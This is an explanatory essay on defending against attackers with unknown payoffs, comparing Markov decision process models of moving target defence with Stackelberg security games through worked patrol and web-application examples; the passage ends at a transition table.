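# Defending against an attacker with unknown payoffs: Markov decision process models compared with Stackelberg games

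## The defender's problem and the terms needed to state it

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who protects a system, and an attacker, who chooses what to attack. Many of these contests last a long time, as when guards patrol the same airport every day or a company runs the same web server for years. A defender who knows what the attacker wants can model the contest as a Stackelberg game, which treats the attacker as rational, and work out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence. A defender who does not know what the attacker wants can instead treat attacks as an uncertain part of the environment and plan with a Markov decision process (MDP).

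Most of the published experiments come from moving target defence (MTD), a computer security technique in which the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that no system can be perfectly secure, so the defender aims to waste the attacker's time and make attacks more expensive. The changes have to be random, because a patient attacker will eventually learn any fixed rotation and can then time an attack to fit it (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*).

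### A web application with four configurations

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) built a web application with four versions, which combine code in PHP or Python with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. Their software converts each version into the others. Attackers can study the site for as long as they like, but an attack on a MySQL flaw fails if the site has since moved to PostgreSQL.

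Moving has a price, the switching cost. A change of language is cheap, because the defender mostly has to reroute traffic to another server. A change of database is dearer, because the defender has to restructure the data and copy it across. Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling*, use the same application with the 2017 costs multiplied by ten, on a scale where a successful attack costs the defender between 29 and 100:

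| From / to | PHP, MySQL | Python, MySQL | PHP, PostgreSQL | Python, PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Python, MySQL | 20 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | 60 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Python, PostgreSQL | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

At the start of each period, the defender either keeps the current configuration or switches to another. The attacker chooses an attack at the same time, without seeing the defender's choice, and the attack hits the configuration the defender has just chosen. At the end of the period, the attacker learns whether the attack worked.

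### What the defender may not know

It helps to distinguish the attacker's abilities, goals and way of choosing actions, because a defender can know one without knowing the others.

The attacker's abilities are the easiest to research. The National Vulnerability Database, a public US government catalogue, records known flaws in PHP, Python and both database systems. From its entries for January 2013 to August 2016, Sengupta and colleagues listed 269 possible attacks for a specialist in databases, 48 for a "mainstream hacker" and 34 for a novice. Such a list is never complete, because some attackers know of unpublished flaws.

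The attacker's goals are harder to determine, because the catalogue describes what an attack does to the victim but contains little about the attacker's motives. A thief who wants customer records gains nothing by knocking the site offline, though an outage may be what the owner fears most.

How an attacker chooses is also separate from its abilities and goals. One attacker may watch the site for months and calculate the best moment to attack, while another with the same abilities and goals runs whatever script is available. The defender can also know an attacker's behaviour without knowing its goals, for example from a log of how often each kind of attack has occurred.

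Bose and colleagues reject the assumption that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most, because the most harmful attack may not serve the attacker's interests, and the attacker may not even know that it exists. The assumption would make the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The defender could then infer the attacker's goals from the defender's own losses.

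In the scoring system behind the web application, security experts rate each published flaw from 0 to 10 for its impact and for how easy it is to exploit, and a formula combines the two into a base score. Sengupta and colleagues use the impact score as the defender's loss and the base score as the attacker's reward, reasoning that an easy attack saves the attacker effort. Two common attack profiles show the mismatch between these payoffs. An attack that anyone on the internet can carry out without logging in, but that does only partial damage, has an impact score of 6.4 and a base score of 7.5. An attack that needs local access and unusual conditions, but compromises the machine completely, has an impact score of 10 and a base score of 6.2. Both players prefer the easier attack, since the attacker gains more from it and the defender loses less, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game.

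### Payoffs, strategies and commitment

A payoff is the number a player assigns to an outcome. The attacker's payoffs express the attacker's goals. In the standard set-up, which *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) follows, each player has a table of payoffs, with a row for each action of the player who moves first and a column for each action of the other. When the defender plays $d$ and the attacker plays $a$, the defender's payoff is $u_D(d,a)$ and the attacker's is $u_A(d,a)$.

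A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If the defender plays each action $d$ with probability $x(d)$, the attacker's expected payoff from attack $a$ is

$$u_A(x,a)=\sum_d x(d)\,u_A(d,a),$$

and the defender's expected payoff has the same form. The attacker's best response to $x$ is the attack with the highest expected payoff:

$$BR(x)=\arg\max_a u_A(x,a).$$

Suppose that the easy attack above works only against MySQL and the hard one only against PostgreSQL, and that a failed attack is worth 0 to both sides. If the defender runs MySQL with probability 0.5 and PostgreSQL otherwise, the attacker expects 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 from the easy attack and 0.5 × 6.2 = 3.1 from the hard one. The attacker therefore chooses the easy attack, and the defender's expected loss is 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2. If the defender lowers the probability of MySQL to 0.4, the easy attack is worth 3.0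 to the attacker and the hard one 3.72. The attacker switches to the hard attack, and the defender's expected loss jumps to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The attacker's best response changes when the defender runs MySQL about 45% of the time. That threshold depends only on the attacker's payoffs, 7.5 and 6.2. A defender who knows only the 6.4 and the 10 cannot calculate it, and so cannot tell a safe adjustment from a harmful one. *Pure or Unstable* (2026), which varies the follower's payoffs while keeping the available strategies fixed, stresses that the best response depends on those payoffs.

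The example also assumed that the attacker knew the defender's probabilities. In a Stackelberg game, the defender is the leader and commits to a strategy, and the attacker is the follower. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states two conditions for commitment: the leader cannot go back on it, and the follower sees it before moving. If the defender commits to a mixed strategy, the attacker sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. In the example, the attacker knows that the site runs MySQL half the time but not whether it is running MySQL tonight. If the attacker best-responds and breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender's best commitment is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

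Companies don't publish their switching probabilities, so the usual justification for the model is that an attacker can estimate them through reconnaissance, by watching enough switches. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, add that defenders seldom change a strategy once it is in place, which gives attackers time to watch. But a finite number of observations still leaves the attacker uncertain about the probabilities. According to *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019), the optimality of the Stackelberg commitment depends on the follower being certain that the leader has committed and knowing the exact strategy.

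### Planning over many periods

So far, each period has been independent of the others. Switching costs link the periods, because the cost of moving the site to a different state depends on its state in the period before.

An MDP is a model of one decision-maker choosing actions over time. It consists of a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, here the four configurations.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the configuration to run next.
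- $P(s'\mid s,d)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $d$ in state $s$. In the web application it is always 0 or 1, since the site goes where the defender sends it.
- $R(s,d)$ is the expected reward for the period, here minus the switching cost and minus the expected loss from attacks.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bose and colleagues use 0.9.

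A rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state is a policy. To find the best one, let $V(s)$ stand for the total discounted reward that the defender can expect from state $s$ onwards under the best possible play. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{d\in A}\Big[R(s,d)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,d)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the most the defender can get from any single action, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. If the defender knows the values of the next states, the equation reduces planning over an endless future to choosing one action. A computer can find these values by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeating with the result. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the guesses converge to the equation's only solution.

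The cost table shows how this foresight can save the defender money. Suppose the site runs PHP with MySQL and the defender wants to move to Python with PostgreSQL. Switching directly costs 100. Going through Python with MySQL costs 20 now and 50 next period, for a total of 20 + 45 = 65 at a discount factor of 0.9. The detour therefore saves 35 in switching costs, and it is the better plan unless the expected attack loss for one period at Python with MySQL exceeds that at Python with PostgreSQL by more than 35. A defender who compares only this period's costs may reject the direct switch as too expensive and never consider the second step of the detour.

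The Bellman equation has no separate term for the attacker, so attackers' behavior can enter only as an average, through $R$ or $P$. To represent the attacker's choices, the model has to become a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe a game that is in one of finitely many states at each stage. Every player chooses an action, and the state and all the actions together determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. For the defender and attacker, $R(s,d)$ becomes a pair of payoffs, $u_D(s,d,a)$ and $u_A(s,d,a)$, and the transition probability becomes $P(s'\mid s,d,a)$. Shapley assumed that play would eventually end. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* extended the theory to play that never ends, which better fits a company with no plan to shut its website.

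If one player in a stochastic game sticks to a fixed policy, the other player faces an ordinary decision problem. Datar and Dujardin (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, use this fact in a game where an attacker probes a server and the defender decides when to restore it to a clean state. The attacker solves a Markov decision process (MDP) when the defender's policy is fixed. If the attacker's policy is fixed instead, the defender solves a partially observable MDP (POMDP), because it cannot be certain whether the server is already compromised. In a POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the state and acts on a probability distribution over states. The MDP is therefore a correct model of the defender's problem as long as the attacker's policy stays the same, even if the defender's own policy changes.

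### Common knowledge, and how much of it the defender needs

Stackelberg models require less than "common knowledge" of payoffs in the exact sense of the term, although writers on both sides often say that the models assume it.

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that the others know, and that the others know that they know.

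Now suppose the defender learns from an intelligence report how much a certain attacker values customer records. The attacker knew this already, so it is now mutual knowledge. It is still not common knowledge, because the attacker does not know that the report exists.

A defender who moves first usually doesn't need the endless hierarchy of common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with the same structure, in which one farmer decides whether to help a neighbour who will later decide whether to return the favour. The first farmer only has to know the neighbour's payoffs, and that the neighbour is rational and knows the game. By the same reasoning, a defender who commits first has to know the attacker's payoffs, and that the attacker will see the commitment and best-respond to it. The attacker only has to know their own payoffs and the defender's probabilities.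 *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* studies this one-sided case, in which the leader knows the follower's payoffs but the follower does not know the leader's.

Bose and colleagues decline to assume that the attacker's rewards are common knowledge, but a Stackelberg model requires less than that. Their objection still applies, because the model requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs, and they think defenders lack that knowledge.

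### The dispute

Bose and colleagues argue that defenders rarely know what attackers want and should not plan as if they did. Systems are too complex for anyone to list every vulnerability in advance, attackers change over time, and their rewards may never become known. In their model, the defender knows only its own losses, estimates from experience which attackers strike where, and plans with a Markov decision process (MDP). The more common practice is to specify both players' payoffs at the outset, as Cheng and colleagues did as recently as 2026.

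Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) describe a different danger in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*. They argue that methods that train a single decision-maker against an environment ignore that the opponent is strategic, which gives attackers a new weakness to exploit. In their tests on the same four-configuration application, a learning defender with no model of a strategic attacker could get caught in a cycle. It moved towards a configuration that had been doing well, the attacker changed attacks, and the configuration stopped doing well.

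The two approaches have more in common than this suggests. Sengupta and Kambhampati also think it unrealistic to expect experts to supply the payoffs in advance. Their defender trains against a simulated attacker, and the simulator returns the attacker's reward after every move. But somebody has to put those rewards into the simulator, so the model still contains the attacker's payoffs. In the web-application tests, they came from the 2017 game.

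The disagreement is about how attackers react to the defender. If they keep attacking in the same proportions whatever the defender does, the defender needs only a record of past attacks and doesn't have to know their motives. If they watch and adjust, a record made while the site ran mostly on MySQL won't reliably predict attacks after it moves to PostgreSQL, and the defender needs some way to predict the change. The defender can use the attacker's payoffs to do this, provided that estimates of them are roughly right and the attacker chooses by them.

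## The Stackelberg game when the attacker's payoffs are known

Security agencies have used Stackelberg games to plan patrols. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to randomise their road checkpoints and the terminals they searched with dogs, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used a similar program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines a class of games that covers both uses.

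### Security games and how to solve them

In a security game, the defender has a limited number of guards to spread over a set of targets, and the attacker picks one target to attack. Each target $t$ has four payoffs. The defender gets $U_D^c(t)$ if a guard is covering the target when the attack comes and $U_D^u(t)$ if not, and the attacker gets $U_A^c(t)$ or $U_A^u(t)$. A guard must always help the defender and hurt the attacker:

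$$U_D^c(t)>U_D^u(t),\qquad U_A^u(t)>U_A^c(t).$$

The game need not be zero-sum, since the attacker may also care about the cost of mounting the attack or its propaganda value.

If a guard covers target $t$ with probability $c_t$, an attack there gives the defender an expected payoff of

$$u_D(c,t)=c_t\,U_D^c(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_D^u(t),$$

and the attacker's expected payoff has the same form. These coverage probabilities keep large problems manageable. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards at 100 targets, but only 100 coverage probabilities. If each guard can stand at any one target, the defender can turn any set of coverage probabilities that adds up to 10 or less into an actual rota.

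In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the defender commits to a strategy $x^*$ and the attacker responds with an attack $a^*$ such that

$$x^*\in\arg\max_x\ \max_{a\in BR(x)}u_D(x,a),\qquad a^*\in\arg\max_{a\in BR(x^*)}u_D(x^*,a).$$

The inner maximum expresses the rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

Finding $x^*$ looks awkward, because the defender's payoff jumps whenever the attacker changes targets. Conitzer and Sandholm got round this in 2006 by treating each attack separately. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, restate the method, which has four steps:

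1. Pick one attack $a$, and consider only the defender strategies against which $a$ is a best response.
2. Find the strategy in that group with the highest payoff for the defender. Because the attack no longer varies, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

$$\max_x\ \sum_d x(d)\,u_D(d,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_d x(d)\,u_A(d,a)\ \ge\ \sum_d x(d)\,u_A(d,a')\ \text{ for every attack } a',$$

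   where the probabilities $x(d)$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

3. Do the same for every other attack. If no strategy makes some attack a best response, its program has no solution and the defender can ignore it.
4. Keep the solution with the highest value.

The defender's payoffs appear only in the quantity to maximise and the attacker's only in the constraints, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs cannot write down the constraints.

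### A patrol with two targets

Suppose there are two targets and one guard. An attack on target 1 costs the defender 10 if the guard is at the other target, and an attack on target 2 costs 4. The attacker gains 2 from target 1 and 6 from target 2. If the guard is at the target, both sides get zero. Target 1 might be an electricity substation, and target 2 a monument whose destruction would bring more publicity. The table gives the defender's payoff first:

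| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 0, 0 | −4, 6 |
| Guard at target 2 | −10, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the guard is at target 1. The attacker expects $2(1-p)$ from target 1 and $6p$ from target 2. These are equal at $p=1/4$. The attacker prefers target 1 when $p<1/4$ and target 2 when $p>1/4$.

The linear program for an attack on target 1 therefore covers values of $p$ up to 1/4. The defender's loss is $10(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=1/4$, where it equals 7.5. The program for target 2 covers values of $p$ from 1/4 upwards. The loss is $4p$, which is also smallest at $p=1/4$, where it equals 1. Since 1 is less than 7.5, in the SSE the defender guards target 1 a quarter of the time and the attacker hits target 2.

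This patrol leaves target 1, which is more valuable to the defender, unguarded three nights out of four. It works because this attacker doesn't much want target 1, so a little protection is enough to deter an attack there.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can use the maximin strategy, which minimizes the largest possible loss. The loss is $10(1-p)$ if the attacker hits target 1 and $4p$ if the attacker hits target 2. The larger loss is minimized when the two are equal, at $p=5/7$, where the defender loses 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever target is attacked. Knowing the attacker's payoffs reduces the loss to 1, a difference of 1.86 per attack.

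The two strategies use different halves of the payoff table. The 5/7 depends only on the defender's losses of 10 and 4, and the 1/4 depends only on the attacker's gains of 2 and 6. Knowing its own losses, even very precisely, would therefore not bring the defender any closer to the SSE.

### Small errors with large costs

At $p=1/4$ the attacker expects 1.5 from either target, so it could just as well choose target 1, and the defender would then lose 7.5 instead of 1.

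The defender can break the tie with little loss. If the guard is at target 1 with probability 0.26, the attacker expects 1.56 from target 2 and 1.48 from target 1, so it strictly prefers target 2, and the defender loses 1.04. Von Stengel and Zamir showed in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the SSE payoff in this way, even if the follower breaks ties against it.

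The defender still has to operate close to the tie, though. *Pure or Unstable* proves that in almost every game where the best commitment is a mixed strategy, the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader strictly worse off. Zero-sum games are an exception, because two responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

Staying just on the right side of the tie requires knowing where it is, and that depends on the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker gains 6 from target 2 but has the wrong figure for target 1, where the true gain is 2. The defender computes the SSE from the wrong figure and commits to it:

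| Believed gain at target 1 | Probability of guarding target 1 | Loss the defender expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 8.57 |
| 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 7.59 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

A defender who believes the gain is 1 guards target 1 only one night in seven. The attacker then expects 1.71 from target 1 and 0.86 from target 2, so it attacks target 1 and the defender loses 8.57. Even an underestimate of 5% raises the loss to 7.59, far above the maximin loss. A defender who believes the gain is 3, an equal error in the other direction, loses only 0.33 more than at the optimum. The believed gain has to reach 15, more than seven times the true figure, before the defender does as badly as with maximin.

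A defender who is unsure should therefore lean towards overestimating the attacker's interest in the target where an attack would hurt most. The first attack reveals an underestimate, but an overestimate is hard to discover afterwards because the attacker hits target 2 as predicted and the losses match the forecast.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that a slight change in the follower's payoffs can sharply reduce the leader's payoff, because the follower may switch to a response that harms the leader much more. They treat an error in the follower's payoffs as if the follower were choosing a slightly suboptimal response, and have the leader plan for the worst such response.

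The attacker's errors can do similar damage. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* considers games in which the leader has two actions, as the defender does here, and the follower sees only a finite sample of the leader's actions. If the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps there, the leader always gets less than the ideal Stackelberg payoff.

In the patrol example, suppose the attacker watches for ten nights and takes the share of nights the guard spent at target 1 as the true probability. If the guard is there with probability 1/4, there is a 53% chance that the attacker will see the guard there on two nights or fewer and conclude that target 1 is the better choice. The defender's average loss over all possible samples is 4.42, which is worse than under the maximin strategy. Guarding target 1 half the time cuts the chance of such a misleading sample to 5% and the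 average loss to 2.16.

### What the attacker needs to know

As Korzhyk and colleagues also point out, the Stackelberg model doesn't require payoffs to be common knowledge. The defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to observe the defender's mixed strategy. An attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour would also have to know the defender's losses, but the small shift from 0.25 to 0.26 removes that requirement.

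Some attackers cannot observe the defence, for example because the officers are undercover. The two sides then in effect choose at the same time, and the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The attacker has to know the defender's payoffs to work out what the defender will do. Korzhyk and colleagues consider that assumption much harder to justify in practice.

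In the patrol example, the attacker can't simply hit target 2 every time in a Nash equilibrium. The defender would respond by keeping the guard there, and the attacker would do better to switch to target 1. The attacker has to mix the two so that the defender has no reason to prefer either post. If the attacker hits target 1 with probability $q$, a guard there saves the defender $10q$ on average, and a guard at target 2 saves $4(1-q)$. These are equal at $q=2/7$. The defender also has to keep the attacker indifferent, which again means guarding target 1 a quarter of the time. The defender's expected loss is

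$$\tfrac{2}{7}\times 7.5+\tfrac{5}{7}\times 1=\tfrac{20}{7}\approx 2.86.$$

The patrol is the same as in the SSE, but the defender loses almost three times as much because the attacker can't see the commitment. An attacker who could see it would stay away from target 1 as long as the guard was there slightly more than a quarter of the time. Without seeing it, the attacker can't react to the extra coverage and hits target 1 in two attacks out of seven.

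The loss also equals the maximin loss. The attack mix of 2/7 and 5/7 makes the defender's loss the same wherever the guard stands, and an attacker who only wanted to hurt the defender would choose the same mix.

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that a leader who can commit gets a payoff at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium. The leader can always commit to its own Nash strategy. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, its best response will be at least as good for the leader as the follower's Nash strategy.

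### When the Stackelberg and Nash patrols coincide

In most games, the best commitment is not a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower plays, the leader does better with Up than with Down, so in the only Nash equilibrium the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing Up and Down with equal probability, the follower is willing to play Right, and the leader gets 2.5.

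In security games, however, Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a defender strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a minimax strategy, meaning one that makes the attacker's best expected payoff as low as possible. A minimax strategy depends only on the attacker's payoffs, so the defender's Nash strategy does not depend on the defender's own losses. If the defender lost 1,000 instead of 10 when target 1 was attacked unguarded, the guard would still be there only a quarter of the time. The attacker's strategy would change instead, with about one in 250 attacks aimed at target 1 rather than two in seven.

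The proof converts the game into a zero-sum one, by keeping the attacker's payoffs and setting the defender's to their negatives. Suppose the attacker hits each target $t$ with probability $a_t$ and the defender considers changing the coverage from $c$ to $c'$. The defender's payoff changes by

$$\sum_t a_t\,(c'_t-c_t)\,\big(U_D^c(t)-U_D^u(t)\big).$$

The defender's ranking of patrols depends on the probability of an attack at each target multiplied by the amount a guard saves there. The zero-sum version of the game changes the savings, but rescaling the attack probabilities can cancel that change and leave the ranking the same. In the patrol example, the savings change from 10 and 4 to 2 and 6, and the attack probabilities change from 2/7 and 5/7 to 3/4 and 1/4. The defender therefore has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, and in the zero-sum game these are the minimax strategies.

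SSE strategies are also Nash strategies if a guard who can cover a group of targets on one patrol can also cover any part of that group alone. This condition holds at the Los Angeles airport, where each unit covers a single target, but not for air marshals, who have to fly complete round trips.

The condition is there because the defender may need to add coverage to some targets and not others. Suppose an SSE left the attacker with more than the minimax payoff. The defender could then add coverage to the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but all of them would be better protected. The defender would do better, so the original strategy could not have been an SSE.

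Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. One guard protects four targets but can cover them only in fixed pairs. In the first pair, an attack on one target does the defender little harm, while an attack on the other does a great deal. The attacker has no interest in the second pair. In the SSE, the guard still covers the second pair half the time, because covering the first pair more often would drive the attacker from the less harmful target to the more harmful one. The defender's payoff is 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard always covers the first pair, the attacker hits the more harmful target, and the defender's payoff is −2.

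The match between SSE and Nash strategies can also fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In another of their games, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker hits two of them. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is attacked with one, so a guard there barely reduces the damage. An attack on either of the other targets loses the defender 3 without a guard and nothing with one. The SSE puts the guard at target 1 two-thirds of the time purely to deter an attack there, and the defender loses 5 in total. If the attacker cannot see the patrol, the guard cannot deter an attack, so the Nash strategy never guards target 1. The attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 in total.

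To see how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When the attacker could hit only one target, the SSE strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even with schedules that broke the condition. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed much more often.

If the two strategies coincide, the defender doesn't have to know whether the attacker can observe the patrol, because the same commitment is an equilibrium strategy whatever the chance of observation. In the patrol example, if that chance is one half, the expected loss is 1.93, halfway between 1 and 2.86.

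This result assumes that an attacker who can't see the patrol knows the defender's losses and plays the Nash mix. An attacker without that knowledge might hit target 1 every time, and the loss would be 7.5. The Stackelberg model also fits some attackers better than others. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, note that poachers generally strike often and do little surveillance, which makes perfect observation and exact best responses less plausible.

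### Commitments over many periods

In the patrol example, the guard can go to either target tonight regardless of last night's location. A patrol boat that has to travel between its targets does not have this freedom, and switching costs similarly limit the owner of a web application. In both cases, the contest is a stochastic game, and the defender commits to a whole policy.

The simplest kind of policy is a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. In an MDP, some stationary policy is always optimal. Vorobeychik and Singh originally published a theorem that the same was true of Stackelberg commitments in stochastic games. They withdrew the theorem in a corrected version of the paper, which includes a counterexample suggested by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

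In security terms, the counterexample has three states. In the first, the attacker can launch an attack that brings it a tiny gain but does enormous damage to the defender. Play then moves to the second state whether or not the attacker attacked. There the defender can penalize the attacker heavily without any loss to itself. Nothing more happens in the third state.

Under a stationary policy, the defender must act the same way in the second state whether or not there was an attack, so attacking does not leave the attacker worse off. If the defender instead commits to imposing the penalty only after an attack, the attacker does not attack and the defender loses nothing. The damage in the first state can be arbitrarily large, so the best stationary policy can be worse than this one by any amount.

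Unlike in an MDP, the defender's commitment also affects the outcome by changing what the attacker expects. Once the defender's policy is fixed and stationary, the attacker's problem is an MDP, but the defender's problem is not, because what the defender threatens to do in the second state changes the attacker's behaviour in the first.

In this example, the defender could solve the problem by including the last attack in the state. In general, however, a policy may depend on the entire history of play, and Vorobeychik and Singh point out that such a policy may have no finite description. In *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard whether the leader remembers nothing, a fixed number of periods or everything. No method is therefore likely to be fast on every large game. For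 a game played once, by contrast, the linear programs above find the answer in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table.

Threats don't always help in a repeated game. In the patrol example, the defender gains nothing from them, however many nights the patrol lasts, provided both sides discount the future equally. The attacker can expect at least 1.5 on any night by choosing the better target, so no threat can push the attacker's average below that. For each unit the attacker gains, the defender loses at least 4/6 of a unit, the ratio at target 2. The defender's average loss is therefore at least 1.5 × 4/6 = 1, which the SSE already achieves.

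An MDP also has a single policy that is best from every starting state. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) gives a two-state game in which no stationary commitment is best from both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader can get 10 from one starting state and 9 from the other, or the reverse, but not 10 from both. A defender in such a game has to know where the game will start, or at least how likely each starting state is.

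These difficulties do not arise in zero-sum games, for which *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that stationary equilibria exist. Vorobeychik and Singh prove a similar result for games in which both players have the same payoffs, but defenders and attackers do not have the same payoffs.

Despite the counterexample, Vorobeychik and Singh computed the best stationary policy, because a computer can at least store one. Their exact formulation was slow, so they also tried restricting the defender to five probability values. On random games with six states, the restricted version took an average of 25 seconds, compared with 1,964 for the exact version. It also found better policies, because the exact version's solver often stopped short of the optimum and found no usable policy in a fifth of cases.

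They applied the method to a single boat patrolling five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. The attacker sees where the boat is, knows the probabilities of its next move, and can attack or wait. The boat can't travel directly between the two most valuable targets. Each target is worth the same to both sides, but the attacker may dislike risk. The more the attacker dislikes risk, the more targets the boat should visit, because the added uncertainty deters the attacker. This effect fades as the players become more patient, since a patient attacker can wait until the boat has committed to one of the two valuable targets and it is safe to attack. Over many periods, the defender therefore has to know how patient and risk-averse the attacker is, as well as what each target is worth to the attacker.

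## How the attacker becomes part of the defender's Markov decision process

A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs may still know how the attacker behaves. If attacks follow known probabilities, the defender can average over them, which reduces the stochastic game to an MDP with the defender as the only decision-maker.

### Averaging over the attacker's choices

Suppose the attacker follows a fixed policy and chooses attack $a$ with probability $y(a\mid s)$ whenever the system is in state $s$. The defender's expected reward and transition probabilities are then

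$$R(s,d)=\sum_a y(a\mid s)\,u_D(s,d,a),\qquad P(s'\mid s,d)=\sum_a y(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,d,a).$$

The transition probabilities and the defender's expected rewards depend only on the state and the defender's action, which is all an MDP requires. The attacker's payoffs don't appear in the model, so two attackers with different goals but the same attack probabilities give the defender the same MDP.

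Suppose the web application runs PHP with MySQL, and 70% of the next period's attacks exploit a MySQL flaw that causes a loss of 60, while the other 30% exploit a PHP flaw that causes a loss of 30. If the defender stays put, the average loss is 42 + 9 = 51. Moving to Python with MySQL raises it to 62, with 20 from the switch and 42 from attacks. Moving to PHP with PostgreSQL raises it to 69, with 60 from the switch and 9 from attacks. The negatives of these losses are the rewards in the Bellman equation.

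The reduction is exact if the attacker's choice depends only on the state. It is also exact if the attacker sees the defender's action first and reacts to it, in which case $y(a\mid s,d)$ replaces $y(a\mid s)$.

An MDP can also model an attacker with a memory, provided the state includes whatever the attacker remembers. Suppose an attacker in the patrol example always hits the target that was unguarded the night before. If the state records which target was guarded the night before, the MDP's solution is to alternate between the targets, and the defender loses nothing. Without that record, the defender can only guard target 1 with the same probability every night, and loses at least 2.86.

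The averaging fails when the attacker responds to the policy itself, meaning the probabilities with which the defender acts. Each defender policy $\pi$ then has its own attack probabilities, $y_\pi(a\mid s)$, and so its own $R$ and $P$, but the Bellman equation holds $R$ and $P$ fixed while comparing the defender's actions. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) of the patrol example, the guard is at target 1 a quarter of the time and the attacker always hits target 2. Against those attacks, guarding target 1 has a reward of −4 and guarding target 2 a reward of 0, so the MDP's solution is to guard target 2 every night. The attacker then switches to target 1, and the loss rises from 1 to 10.

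In principle, the defender could still use an MDP by defining the state as the patrol's whole history. Even an attacker who estimates the defender's probabilities by watching would then be reacting to the state. But the patrol has more than a billion possible histories after 30 nights, and the defender would have to know how the attacker draws conclusions from each one to set the attack probabilities.

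### Transitions, rewards or a constraint

Models of moving target defence (MTD) differ in where they put the attacker. Zheng and Siami Namin (2019), in *Markov Decision Process to Enforce Moving Target Defence Policies*, put it mainly in the transition probabilities. They doubt that attackers choose rationally at every step, and their model contains no attacker payoffs. A network is running normally, targeted, exploited or breached, and the defender can wait, defend or reset the system. The attacker appears as the chance that things get worse, and as fixed costs that the defender bears when an attacker probes, exploits or breaches the network. With the probabilities in their simulations, an exploited network moves as follows:

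| Defender's action | To normal | Stays exploited | To breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Defend | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Reset | 1 | 0 | 0 |

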